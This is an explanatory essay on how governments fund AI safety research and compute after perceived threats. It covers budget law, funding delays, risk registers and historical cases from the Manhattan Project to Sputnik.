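# How quickly governments fund AI safety research and compute after a perceived threat

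## How public money reaches a new problem and how its speed is measured

Governments pay for research, equipment and computing power out of budgets that legislatures approve, usually once a year. But when a war begins, an epidemic spreads or a technology fails in public, ministers may promise large sums within days and legislatures may approve them within weeks, although the laboratories or machines they pay for are usually ready much later.

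On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after artificial intelligence (AI) models had uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Two days later the British government promised more money for AI safety, including an extra £120 million for its AI Security Institute (AISI), according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A Budget was due on 28 October anyway, so the timing alone does not prove that the shutdowns caused the promise. It is also unclear from the promise when anyone will have a better test of a dangerous model, because that depends on a series of steps that rarely make the news.

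### What the money would buy

AI safety research involves testing AI systems for dangerous abilities and making them behave as intended. AISI, which Britain founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests the most powerful models before their developers release them. A tester might check whether a model can break into a bank's network, or whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to get round them. Alignment research aims to keep a system following human goals and open to human oversight as it becomes more capable. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) used this description in July 2025, in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, when it opened an alignment fund of just over £15 million. Most money of this kind pays for researchers, who also need computers for their work.

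Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train, run and test AI models. Testing a large model can require running it many thousands of times, and experiments on training methods require training a model. Chips also need suitable facilities. Key4biz's *Chip AI, la Casa Bianca prepara 9 miliardi per l'intelligence*, which relays a New York Times story of May 2026, reports that American intelligence agencies need buildings with enormous power supplies, liquid cooling and far stricter security than a commercial data centre has before they can use Nvidia's newest processors on secret networks. The same machine can model a storm, sift intercepted messages or test an AI system, so a budget line for "AI compute" pays for safety research only if someone reserves machine time for it.

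Companies already pay for AI safety research and compute. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, had operating expenses of more than $12 billion last year, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. AISI's extra £120 million is a little over 1 percent of that. Most of Anthropic's spending is not on safety, but the comparison raises the question of why a government should add anything.

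The usual argument for publicly funding safety work is that a company bears the whole cost and collects only part of the benefit. Many AI harms fall on third parties, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) argues that companies have weaker reasons to invest in preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) applies the same reasoning to robustness, the capacity to absorb shocks, because a developer that slows down or pays for standby capacity bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit. Research findings also spill over to competitors, and research must be funded before anyone knows what it will produce. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) treats this as the standard case for public grants, at least for exploratory work, though it suggests that compulsory insurance might also help.

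Markets may underfund some AI safety work but not all of it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally pushes the product firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may spend too little, because it cannot charge for all the value its safety work creates. The result is theoretical, with no estimate of the shortfall, but it suggests that public money would add most by funding research that many developers could use and none could fully charge for. Governments would also have a reason to fund safety work even if companies spent generously, because a state that means to regulate or buy AI models wants test results from someone other than the seller.

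### From proposal to result

Public money follows roughly the same path in every government. Someone proposes a sum, the legislature authorises the programme and approves its funding, an agency commits the money and then pays it out, and what it paid for eventually starts working.

In the United States, permission for a programme and the money to run it are legally separate. An authorisation is a law that allows a programme to exist and may name a sum, but provides no money. An appropriation is a law that lets an agency commit public money. Saturno and Lynch explain in *The Appropriations Process* (2023) that Congress need not fund what it has authorised. It can also fund something it never authorised, in which case the appropriation in effect serves as its own authorisation. News coverage often confuses the two, but a bill that authorises a billion dollars for AI testing may never lead to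 any funding.

The next step is the obligation, a binding commitment to pay. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, gives the example of the Defense Department signing a contract for equipment. The outlay is the payment. The time between the two depends on what the agency is buying. An account that mostly covers salaries might pay out 90 percent of its money in the first year, and a construction account perhaps 20 percent. An agency can also delay before it commits any money. The law generally forbids agencies to withhold appropriated money, but in July 2026 members of Congress were asking why nearly $1 billion in National Science Foundation grants had not gone out, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026).

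The budget calendar can delay a new programme as much as the legal steps do. The president's request is due in early February for a fiscal year that begins on 1 October, so a new programme that enters the ordinary cycle waits about eight months even if everything runs on time. Saturno and Lynch count only four years since fiscal 1977 in which Congress finished all its regular spending bills before the year began, most recently for fiscal 1997. When the bills are late, Congress passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps agencies running at roughly last year's level. Most of these resolutions forbid agencies to start new programmes. An AI testing programme can therefore be authorised, widely supported and included in a pending bill, but still be unable to begin. Congress can get money to it sooner through supplemental appropriations, which fund urgent needs outside the yearly budget.

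In Britain, by contrast, the Budget and the multi-year spending review set out plans, and Parliament holds no formal vote on the spending review. Legal authority to spend is granted each year, when departments submit Estimates of their needs and Parliament turns them into Supply and Appropriation Acts, typically by mid-July for the main round and before the end of March for changes. According to the Institute for Government's *Government spending*, backbench members cannot propose increases, and the Commons usually approves the Estimates without a recorded vote. Legal authority for money promised in an October Budget may take months, but it is almost certain to come if the Treasury has actually included the money in the plans.

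With Edinburgh's supercomputer, that last condition was in doubt. In October 2023 the Conservative government announced that the University of Edinburgh would host the country's first exascale computer, a machine capable of a billion billion calculations a second, with a start date in 2025. The university had spent £31 million on a building for it by 2 August 2024, when a new Labour government withdrew the funding, according to Data Center Dynamics' *University of Edinburgh's vice-chancellor lobbies politicians to restore exascale supercomputer funding*. DSIT said that the previous government had promised £800 million but never formally allocated it. Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with 750m funding pledge* (2025) notes that Conservatives have repeatedly contested this. Labour then pledged £750 million in June 2025, and builders broke ground a year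 later. *UK's £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026), from the university's supercomputing centre, EPCC, gives autumn 2027 as the completion date for the site. That would be about four years after the Conservative announcement and a little over two years after Labour's.

### Five dates and four delays

In *Why Does GDP Move Before Government Spending*, Briganti, Brunet and Sellemi (2026) argue that government spending is a long process with no single date. They assembled a quarterly record of American military contracts from 1947 to 2019 and compared it with procurement spending in the national accounts. The two series match best when recorded spending trails contracts by about nine months. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, contracts peaked in fiscal 2008 and recorded spending peaked roughly two years later. Part of the lag comes from an accounting convention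 that counts a half-built aircraft as the manufacturer's inventory until the government takes delivery, but the convention reflects a real delay, because the government does not have the aircraft yet. Briganti and colleagues quote Winston Churchill, who told the Commons in December 1951 that every munitions programme he had seen had lagged behind its plans.

Five dates are enough to make most cases comparable.

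- The shock is a sudden, widely noticed event that makes a threat seem urgent to voters and officials.
- The request is the day the government first asks for, or publicly promises, a stated sum.
- The law is the one that provides the money: an appropriation in the United States, a Supply and Appropriation Act in Britain. An authorisation does not count.
- The first contract or grant is the first binding commitment to someone who will do the work.
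- The first usable result is the first thing that people can put to use, such as a test that informs a decision about a model, or a computer that runs researchers' jobs.

Four delays separate these dates. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an AI system disables a country's payment network. A week later, a minister announces 50 million for research on testing such systems. The legislature approves the money on day 120. The agency writes a call for proposals, reviews the bids and signs its first grant on day 330. The winning team hires staff, negotiates access to models, waits for chips, and delivers its first working test on day 730, two years after the shock.

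| Delay | From | To | Days (invented) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Shock | Request for money | 7 | 1% |
| Enactment | Request | Law | 113 | 15% |
| Contracting | Law | First contract or grant | 210 | 29% |
| Delivery | First contract or grant | First usable result | 400 | 55% |

Delivery is the longest delay in this example. If the legislature had approved the money on the day of the announcement, the test would still have arrived on day 617. Halving the delivery delay would save 200 days, nearly twice as much as eliminating the enactment delay. The length of each stage varies in real programmes, and a badly timed continuing resolution could easily make enactment the longest. Still, the week between shock and announcement, which is the part the public sees, will rarely account for much of the total.

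Measures of speed should also include the time between the first serious warning and the shock. Otherwise, a government that ignored a danger for ten years and then funded a response within ten days of the shock would look quick. This interval is the hardest to measure because someone has warned of almost every danger. A reasonable starting point is the first formal warning from an official body or from experts the government had consulted.

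### Size, and whether the money is new

The speed of funding means little unless the amount is also known, because any government can find a small sum quickly. The absolute amount determines what the money can buy. The amount relative to the agency's previous budget roughly indicates how far the government has changed course and how hard the money will be to spend well. Spread over two years, the hypothetical 50 million would more than triple the budget of an agency that had been spending 10 million a year, but would add only 0.5% to that of a department with 5 billion a year.

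The American request for chips for intelligence agencies looks different on the two measures. By May 2026 the White House had approved a request for $9 billion, which is very large by the standards of AI safety research. But it was only about 12 percent of the $78.1 billion that Congress had appropriated for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. That appropriation was $3.8 billion less than the agencies had asked for, so they may not receive all they request. According to Key4biz, even instant approval would have left a long wait while Amazon Web Services and other suppliers built secure facilities for the chips.

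World Journal's *白宮祕撥90億 為情報機構AI加把勁*, which draws on the same New York Times story, reports that officials were also shifting $800 million from elsewhere to get computing power sooner, without waiting for Congress to act on the whole sum. This is moved money, which the legislature has already voted for one purpose and an agency uses for another. American budget officials call this reprogramming when it happens within a single account. Moved money can skip most of the enactment delay, but it leaves less for its original purpose. New money adds to what the government would otherwise have spent, while relabelled money pays, under a new name, for work that was going to happen anyway. Relabelled money is the fastest of the three because only the description of the spending has to change, so ranking governments by speed alone would favour those that had done the least.

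The Genesis Mission, an American programme to use AI in science, shows how hard it can be to tell new money from money that has been moved or relabelled. President Trump launched it in November 2025 without a defined budget. In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal "commitments", which covered research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities from more than 15 agencies (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. By his account, much of the $5 billion looks moved or relabelled. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) recounts that Darío Gil, who runs the programme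 at the Department of Energy, rejects reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. Settling such a dispute requires comparing the agencies' accounts from before and after the announcement, line by line, but those figures usually come out much later.

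## Why governments rarely pay for protection before a shock

On 16 November 2026 a House of Lords committee described British emergency planning as "out of date, underfunded and untested". It listed malicious AI activity among the dangers, along with cyber attacks and hostile states (The National, *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'*, 2026). The committee wanted more long-term prevention and less reliance on emergency response (Raj, *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report*, 2026). A different Lords committee had asked for much the same five years earlier. Its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (House of Lords, 2021), concluded that prevention costs far less than response but that the government has strong reasons not to pay for it.

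### Voters, budgets and unnamed beneficiaries

The best-known evidence on voters comes from American natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with data on federal spending and estimated disaster damage. They divided the spending into relief, mostly direct payments such as compensation for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They then tested whether the president's party gained votes in counties where either kind of spending had risen. Their model compared each county with itself over time and removed effects shared by the whole country in each election, so neither a county's lasting party loyalty nor a national recession could explain the result.

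Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief but on average did not respond to spending on preparedness, and dropping any one election from the data did not change that. Federal spending also favored relief. From 1985 to 2004, natural disasters caused about $16.5 billion of damage a year, and the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. For every dollar of relief, it spent 28 cents on preparedness in the three years before the 1988 election and one cent before the 2004 election, or five cents including fire department grants aimed mainly at terrorism.

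Healy and Malhotra also estimated the value of preparedness by comparing damage in each county with preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. Spending 1 percent more was associated with about 0.13 percent less damage, or 0.11 percent after they allowed for earlier relief and earlier damage. One percent of preparedness spending was about $2 million a year, and 0.11 percent of the damage was about $18 million, which gives a rough return of nine to one. Their own estimate was that each dollar spent on preparedness saved more than $7 within a single election cycle and about $15 over all future years.

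Later estimates are lower but still show benefits exceeding costs. Research that the House of Lords committee cited in 2021 puts the average benefit of reducing disaster risk at about four times the cost, and America's National Institute of Building Sciences has put the return on federal mitigation grants at about six to one. Fifteen therefore looks like the top of the range. These figures do not apply to AI safety research, because they rest on decades of damage records and on projects, such as flood walls, that engineers already know how to build.

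The reasons voters behave this way are less clear. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study in the journal *Political Behavior* that traced opposition to missing or mistaken information about policy, rather than to a lack of personal experience of disasters. If so, better information might change voters' minds more than living through a flood. Voters may also have a sensible reason for caution, because they can see a relief cheque but cannot easily tell whether a flood wall is necessary or a favour to a builder.

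The statistician David Spiegelhalter and his colleague Alexandra Freeman also told the 2021 House of Lords inquiry that any one major risk is unlikely to occur during a given government's term, so governments have little incentive to prepare for it. A minister who does prepare may have to explain spending that looks wasted.

Even a minister who wants to spend has to work with a budget that mostly carries over from the year before. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky described this habit, known as incremental budgeting, in the 1960s. Officials treat last year's figure as a base that hardly anyone questions, and argue about small increases, because nobody could justify every line from scratch each year. But a new programme has no base, so it has to compete for the increase with existing programmes, whose staff and clients know what they stand to lose.

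The Treasury's method of comparing costs and benefits also makes spending on protection harder to justify. British officials discount future benefits, and at the standard rate of 3.5 percent a year, £100 of damage avoided in 30 years counts as about £36 today. Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, told the House of Lords committee that this method does not suit insurance against rare catastrophes. He also doubted that a minister for resilience would help, because such a minister would lack the rank to make the Chancellor spend more on "something that is not happening".

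The people who would be saved by prevention also cannot lobby for it, because they do not know who they are. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that strangers will send money to a named six-year-old who needs an operation, but few will grieve over a tax decision that slightly raises the number of preventable deaths in hospitals. A farmer who has lost a crop can write to Congress, but someone whose savings are safe because a tester found a flaw in an AI model will probably never hear about it. Companies that sell chips and data centres to governments do know that they will benefit, which may make compute easier to fund in advance than safety research.

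Finally, governments have to weigh warnings about AI against warnings about other risks. Britain's 2026 register of national risks contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). DSIT, which runs AISI, also coordinates planning for severe space weather, and the National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) criticises the limited testing of plans for responding to it. Experts surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranked harm from AI only 30th among risks over the next two years.

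### What a risk register leaves out

The British government keeps an internal list of dangers, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. Emergency planners start from these documents, so if a danger is missing from them, there may be no plan for it and no department asking for money to deal with it.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published an older internal guide to how officials chose which risks to include. A risk had to have a credible possibility of occurring within two years, which in general meant evidence of at least a 1-in-100,000 chance in the next year. For deliberate attacks, officials could instead rely on credible evidence that someone had the intent and the capability, and that Britain was vulnerable. Risks that fell short went "under review". Officials could also leave out a risk if there was not enough evidence to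 assess it.

Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the 2021 House of Lords inquiry that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer". Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergencies unit, defended the two-year horizon to the same inquiry, saying that a shorter period allows a more detailed assessment. Officials later extended the horizon for non-malicious risks, and in January 2023 the minister Baroness Neville-Rolfe told the Lords that the main focus was on the next five years, according to Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023). The UK government still assesses malicious risks over two years, reasoning that these change faster.

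The risk of a criminal group using an AI model to attack a water company would therefore fall under the two-year test, while the risk of a model accidentally escaping its developer's control would fall under the five-year one. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-year limit for emerging risks in general, which is out of date for accidents. The likelihood floor, to which the paper also objects, is very low at 1 in 100,000 a year, and forecasts cited in the paper put severe AI risks well above it. The demand for evidence is probably a bigger problem, since officials cannot easily estimate the odds of something that has never happened.

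How the UK government classifies a risk matters even more. The government separates acute risks, such as a fire or a terrorist attack, from chronic ones that do their damage over many years, and it puts AI in the chronic group with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 such risks but does not score their likelihood, because the government thought probabilistic methods worked less well for them. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next national register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The minister Dan Jarvis did not promise to include them and replied that DSIT's own AI risk register already covered them (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

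The July 2026 edition still classed AI as a chronic risk, though it added an entry for digital failures and required officials to show how AI might worsen other emergencies. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this approach excludes sudden AI crises by definition. They may overstate the gap, since DSIT keeps its own register, but that is a weak substitute for one that planners across the country use.

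A high ranking on the register does not guarantee money either. Britain had placed a pandemic in its top tier of security risks for a decade when Covid-19 arrived. Officials had tested their plans in 2016 in an exercise called Cygnus, but the House of Lords committee found that they had not put the exercise's central lessons into practice.

### Uranium, 1939 to 1942

Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt on 2 August 1939 warning that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and hinting that Germany was interested. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had drafted much of the letter, wanted support for experiments. Roosevelt received it on 11 October and set up an advisory committee, which met ten days later and soon recommended buying materials. The Army and Navy had transferred $6,000 for the materials by 20 February 1940, 202 days after Einstein signed.

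In the summer of 1940 the committee asked for $140,000. A new research agency under the engineer Vannevar Bush had taken over the work, and it initially provided $40,000. By November 1941 officials had approved sixteen projects worth about $300,000 in all.

The Americans had lacked an estimate of what building a bomb would require, and British scientists then supplied one. In July 1941 their MAUD Committee concluded that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would produce an explosion equal to 1,800 tons of TNT, that a plant would cost about £5 million, and that the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. Bush took the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October and won approval for a much larger research effort.

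On 17 June 1942 Roosevelt approved a $90 million plan for what became known as the Manhattan Project, with $54 million for construction, $31 million for research and development, and $5 million for contingencies. That December he approved an expansion to about half a billion dollars. The project had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945.

The full programme began 1,050 days after Einstein's letter, and the first test explosion followed 1,125 days later. The government therefore took almost as long to decide to build a bomb as to build one. Part of the wait was reasonable, because in 1939 nobody had shown that a chain reaction in uranium could sustain itself, and Einstein thought that a bomb might be too heavy to carry by air. But $6,000 was very little to spend on resolving those doubts.

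The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor no doubt made the later sums easier to approve, but it came on 7 December 1941, two months after Bush's meeting with Roosevelt. A credible estimate of size, cost and date had already started the change of course. This might encourage AI safety researchers somewhat, although no one has yet produced a similarly concrete estimate of what making advanced AI safe would cost.

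### Mine-resistant vehicles, 2005 to 2007

On 17 February 2005, US Marine commanders in western Iraq submitted an urgent request for 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles, whose V-shaped hulls deflect blasts from below. Brigadier General Dennis Hejlik, who signed the request, wrote that the Marines could not continue to take "serious and grave casualties" when a solution was already on sale, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Study*. Scientific uncertainty therefore cannot explain why the Marines lacked this protection.

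The Marine Corps chose a cheaper option than the one Hejlik had requested. In June 2005 its commandant decided to replace the Humvees in Iraq with armoured ones, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008). In August the command responsible for new equipment stopped processing Hejlik's request. The Inspector General's auditors found that the armoured Humvee did not adequately protect Marines from bombs exploding underneath it and that such attacks were increasing, according to Stars and Stripes' *Probe* (2008).

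Robert Gates, who had become defence secretary in December 2006, made mine-resistant vehicles the Pentagon's top purchasing priority on 2 May 2007, 804 days after the request. The Pentagon then found money easily. In July it asked Congress to let it move nearly $1.2 billion to buy more of the vehicles, and about 1,500 were in Iraq by the end of the year. It eventually bought more than 27,000, for $40 billion to $50 billion, depending on which costs are included. At the typical price of $500,000 to $1 million each, the 1,169 vehicles originally requested would have cost roughly $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion.

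The people at risk here were known, and some were already dying. The request failed partly because the Humvee already had a place in the Marines' plans and budget, and partly because the warning did not reach senior leaders. Franz Gayl, a civilian science adviser to the Marines, wrote in an internal study that staff had not told a later commandant how serious the request was. The Pentagon had known about the threat from mines and roadside bombs before the war began in 2003 but had not funded vehicles to withstand them, according to audit findings released by the watchdog group POGO.

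Several details remain in dispute. In July 2007, Hejlik said that buying the Humvees had been right and that he had wanted the new vehicles within two to five years. The auditors replied that he had clearly made the new vehicles an urgent top priority in his request, CBS News reported. Gayl believed that buying them in 2005 could have prevented hundreds of deaths and injuries, but the Marine Corps dismissed this as a personal opinion. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan later found that the new vehicles reduced deaths little more than armoured Humvees had. If they are right, the delay led to fewer deaths than Gayl thought, and the Pentagon overspent when it did buy the vehicles.

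### The year 2000 problem

Governments do sometimes pay in advance, as the United States did to fix the year 2000 computer problem. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they might read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate pensions, interest or maintenance dates. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan warned President Clinton about this on 31 July 1996, enclosing a study by Congress's researchers. In February 1997 the White House budget office estimated that repairing federal systems would cost $2.3 billion. The repairs eventually cost more than $8 billion. Congress provided $3.35 billion of this as emergency money on 21 October 1998, 437 days before 1 January 2000. The Commerce Department put total American spending, most of it by companies, at about $100 billion.

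Washington did not react especially fast. The emergency money came 812 days after Moynihan's letter, about as long as the Marines waited for Gates. But everyone knew when the failures would begin, so officials could not safely put off the work for another year. Programmers also knew how to search the code for two-digit dates, correct or replace the program, and test it with the clock set forward. Agencies could therefore estimate the cost, and Congress could count how many systems were ready. Each organisation was also largely protecting itself, so it had less reason to wait for someone else to pay.

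Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about why. Sceptics point out that Italy, Russia and other countries that had prepared much less also had few serious failures. Defenders of the spending reply that those countries relied less on computers and could use repairs that others had paid for. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the repairs, and voters face the same difficulty when they judge a flood wall.

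Some AI risks resemble the year 2000 problem. When a model finds a flaw in a language like PHP, engineers know what is broken and can usually patch it. But most AI safety research has no agreed deadline, and researchers are still working out which faults advanced systems will have and whether their methods can fix them. Officials therefore cannot give a finance ministry the kind of estimate that Congress received in 1997.

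### The case for waiting

Most warnings do not come true in the form or at the time people expect. In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new swine flu, and experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. On 24 March President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided it within weeks. Doctors vaccinated more than 40 million people that autumn. The pandemic never arrived, but the vaccine appears to have caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, per 100,000 people vaccinated. The government stopped the programme in December.

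Governments that spend early can also prepare for the wrong version of a real threat. Influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, as Mengesha and colleagues note, but planners did not anticipate a virus that spread so widely through people without symptoms.

Economists call the benefit of waiting option value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that protection costs 100 and would prevent a loss of 600, and that the danger has a 10 percent chance of being real. Doing nothing costs 60 on average, which is less than paying for protection now. But if the government can wait a year, learn whether the danger is real and still buy the protection in time, it pays 100 only one time in ten, for an average cost of 10.

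That result depends on the protection arriving in time. If half the loss occurs before it is ready, waiting costs 400 when the danger is real (100 for the protection and 300 for the damage). At a 10 percent chance of danger, that averages 40, which is still less than the 100 it costs to pay now. At 25 percent the two options cost the same, and above that the government should act immediately. Slower delivery or a larger loss would lower the threshold.

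Waiting also helps only if the government learns something in the meantime. In Iraq, further delay gave the Marines little new information and led to casualties among them. In the uranium case, more information was worth having, but someone had to fund the experiments to produce it.

The argument for waiting is strongest for a large purchase of specialised chips that may be out of date before researchers agree on which experiments to run. It is much weaker for testing models and studying how they fail, because a government would use that research to find out whether it needs the chips.

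## How a shock leads to a large budget increase

Governments that have ignored a warning for years sometimes spend heavily within months of a shock. Political scientists and economists have several explanations for this, which differ on how much the shock itself contributes and what happens to the money once the alarm fades.

### Windows, friction and ratchets

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials and lobbyists in Washington in the late 1970s to find out how ideas reached the government's agenda. He built on a 1972 model in which problems, solutions and decision-makers exist independently and combine unpredictably, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) recounts. In a 1984 book, Kingdon described three "streams". In the problem stream, statistics, complaints about existing programmes or a crisis lead officials to see a condition as a problem. In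 the policy stream, specialists draft and criticise proposals, often for years. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and what politicians take to be the public mood. A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide.

Kingdon would therefore expect the money that follows a shock to go mainly to proposals that existed before it. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often moves to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch. They add that many policy windows open but most close unused.

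Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, defined the shock more narrowly so that researchers could test its effects. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), his "potential focusing event" is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals that harm is possible, the harm falls on a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand which events will have much effect. DeLeo and colleagues think Covid-19 does not meet this definition, because the disease spread over weeks and across the world, and officials knew about it before the public did. Congress still passed emergency spending quickly in 2020, so a crisis can evidently lead to fast funding without meeting Birkland's definition.

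Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain that spending can stay flat for a long time before a shock because politicians can attend to only a few subjects at once. Politicians leave most policy to small groups of committees, agencies and interest groups that have little reason to change it, so evidence of a problem accumulates without much response. When national politicians turn to the subject, they may make years of adjustments at once. Baumgartner and Jones call this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. It adds rare, large changes to the incremental budgeting that Wildavsky described.

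In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that American government grew like a ratchet. Spending and official powers rose sharply in wars and depressions and then fell, but not all the way back to where they would have been without the crisis. New agencies have staff who defend them, companies come to depend on the contracts, and voters get used to a larger state. The claim is hard to test because nobody can observe how much the government would have spent without the crisis, and a government that was already growing would have been larger ten years later anyway.

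These explanations answer partly different questions, so a single case can fit all of them, but some findings would count against each. A large programme that officials designed from scratch after a shock would weaken Kingdon's explanation. Baumgartner and Jones would be wrong if budgets rose and fell with the size of the danger, and Higgs would be wrong if spending soon returned to its earlier trend.

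### How often budgets leap

In 2009 Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues published *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, which compared budgets in Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany and the United States. The years covered differ by country, and the longest series go back to the nineteenth century. The researchers calculated how much spending changed each year and counted how often changes of each size occurred.

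Jones and colleagues found that most budgets hardly moved in most years, while moderate changes were scarcer and huge changes far more common than in a bell curve. If yearly changes were the sum of many small, independent pressures, they would roughly follow a bell curve, with moderate changes common and very large ones almost unknown.

As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 yearly budget changes average 3 percent growth, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The table compares a bell curve with a fat-tailed curve (a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom) that has the same average and standard deviation.

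| Distance from the average | Bell curve | Fat-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 points | 383 | 550 |
| 5 to 30 points | 614 | 436 |
| More than 30 points | 3 | 14 |
| More than 50 points (included above) | Fewer than 0.001 | 3 |

An agency's budget would grow by more than 53 percent about once in 3.5 million years if budget changes followed the bell curve, but about once in 600 years if they followed the fat-tailed curve. At the second rate, one of the several hundred budget lines in a government might grow that much every year or two.

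Jones and colleagues found the same general pattern of budget changes in presidential and parliamentary systems. In most countries, increases were more prone to extremes than cuts. They suggest that a sense of urgency spreads among politicians when they are adding money, whereas cuts involve more bargaining with people who stand to lose.

They also argued that the changes follow a power law, meaning that their frequency falls as a fixed power of their size. That claim is less secure. Fatke (2019), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, retested it on 204 yearly changes in total spending, and separately on domestic and defence spending. He could not rule out a power law, but other fat-tailed curves fitted about as well, and only 60 of the 204 changes in total spending were large enough to help decide between them. Workman and Thomas (2024) describe a continuing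 dispute over how best to measure the tails. The finding that the tails are fat has held up better. Epp and Baumgartner, in *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?*, removed features of the American data that might have created fat tails artificially, and the overall shape of the distribution changed only slightly.

None of this proves that shocks cause large budget increases. A budget may also grow sharply because a new party has won an election or because ministers have merged two agencies. Small budgets, including most of those for AI safety research, are especially prone to large percentage increases, but even a very large one may not buy much.

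### Sputnik, 1957 to 1960

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Official and advisory groups had warned American officials about Soviet technology in 1952, 1954 and 1955, according to a history that ARPA, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, commissioned in the 1970s. President Eisenhower had responded by speeding up work on long-range missiles, but he did so in secret, which made the Soviet successes look even larger to the public.

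Eisenhower resisted a rush to increase spending. He believed the Soviet Union hoped to weaken the American economy by provoking expensive overreactions. He said that Sputnik had not changed national security "one iota", and his deputy defence secretary, Donald Quarles, told Congress that he saw no cause for national alarm. Senators, including Lyndon Johnson, accused the administration of indecision. Eisenhower later admitted that the intensity of public concern had surprised him more than anything else about Sputnik.

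That autumn an advisory panel, the Gaither Committee, proposed a national system of fallout shelters that would have cost more than $20 billion. Eisenhower rejected the proposal, even though the plan was ready and the public was frightened. He did give way on research and space, and asked for more money for both.

| Date | What happened | Days after the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Shock | Sputnik reaches orbit, 4 October 1957 | 0 |
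| Request | Eisenhower asks for about $1.3 billion in supplemental defence money, early January 1958 | About 95 |
| Law | Supplemental defence appropriation, 11 February 1958 | 130 |
| First contract or grant | ARPA orders moon probes from the Air Force and the Army, 27 March 1958 | 174 |
| First usable result | TIROS 1, a weather satellite, reaches orbit, 1 April 1960 | 910 |

The table combines several programmes because none went through all the steps in order. In this combined timeline, delivery took about four-fifths of the total time. The first American satellite, Explorer 1, went up much sooner, on 31 January 1958, but the Army launched it on a rocket it had already developed.

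On 7 February 1958, 126 days after Sputnik, the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, signed the directive that created ARPA (later renamed DARPA), according to DARPA's *ARPA is born*. McElroy saw the agency mainly as a way to stop the Army, Navy and Air Force from competing over missiles and space, a problem that predated the satellite. For its first few months, ARPA ran largely on an emergency fund that the Pentagon already had. It then received $520 million for fiscal 1959, part of which came with existing projects that it took over. By fiscal 1961 its budget had fallen to just over $200 million, because most of the space projects had moved again, to the armed services or to NASA, the new civilian space agency. These included TIROS, which ARPA began in 1958 and handed to NASA in 1959, according to DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise*.

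At first, NASA was largely a reorganisation too, and it could start quickly because it inherited people who were already doing the work. Eisenhower's advisers sent Congress a bill in April 1958, both houses passed it on 16 July, and he signed it on 29 July, 298 days after Sputnik's launch. According to *Birth of NASA*, the agency took over more than 8,000 employees and over $100 million from an aeronautics committee, and satellite and rocket projects from the armed services. The Defense Department was also to hand over $117 million.

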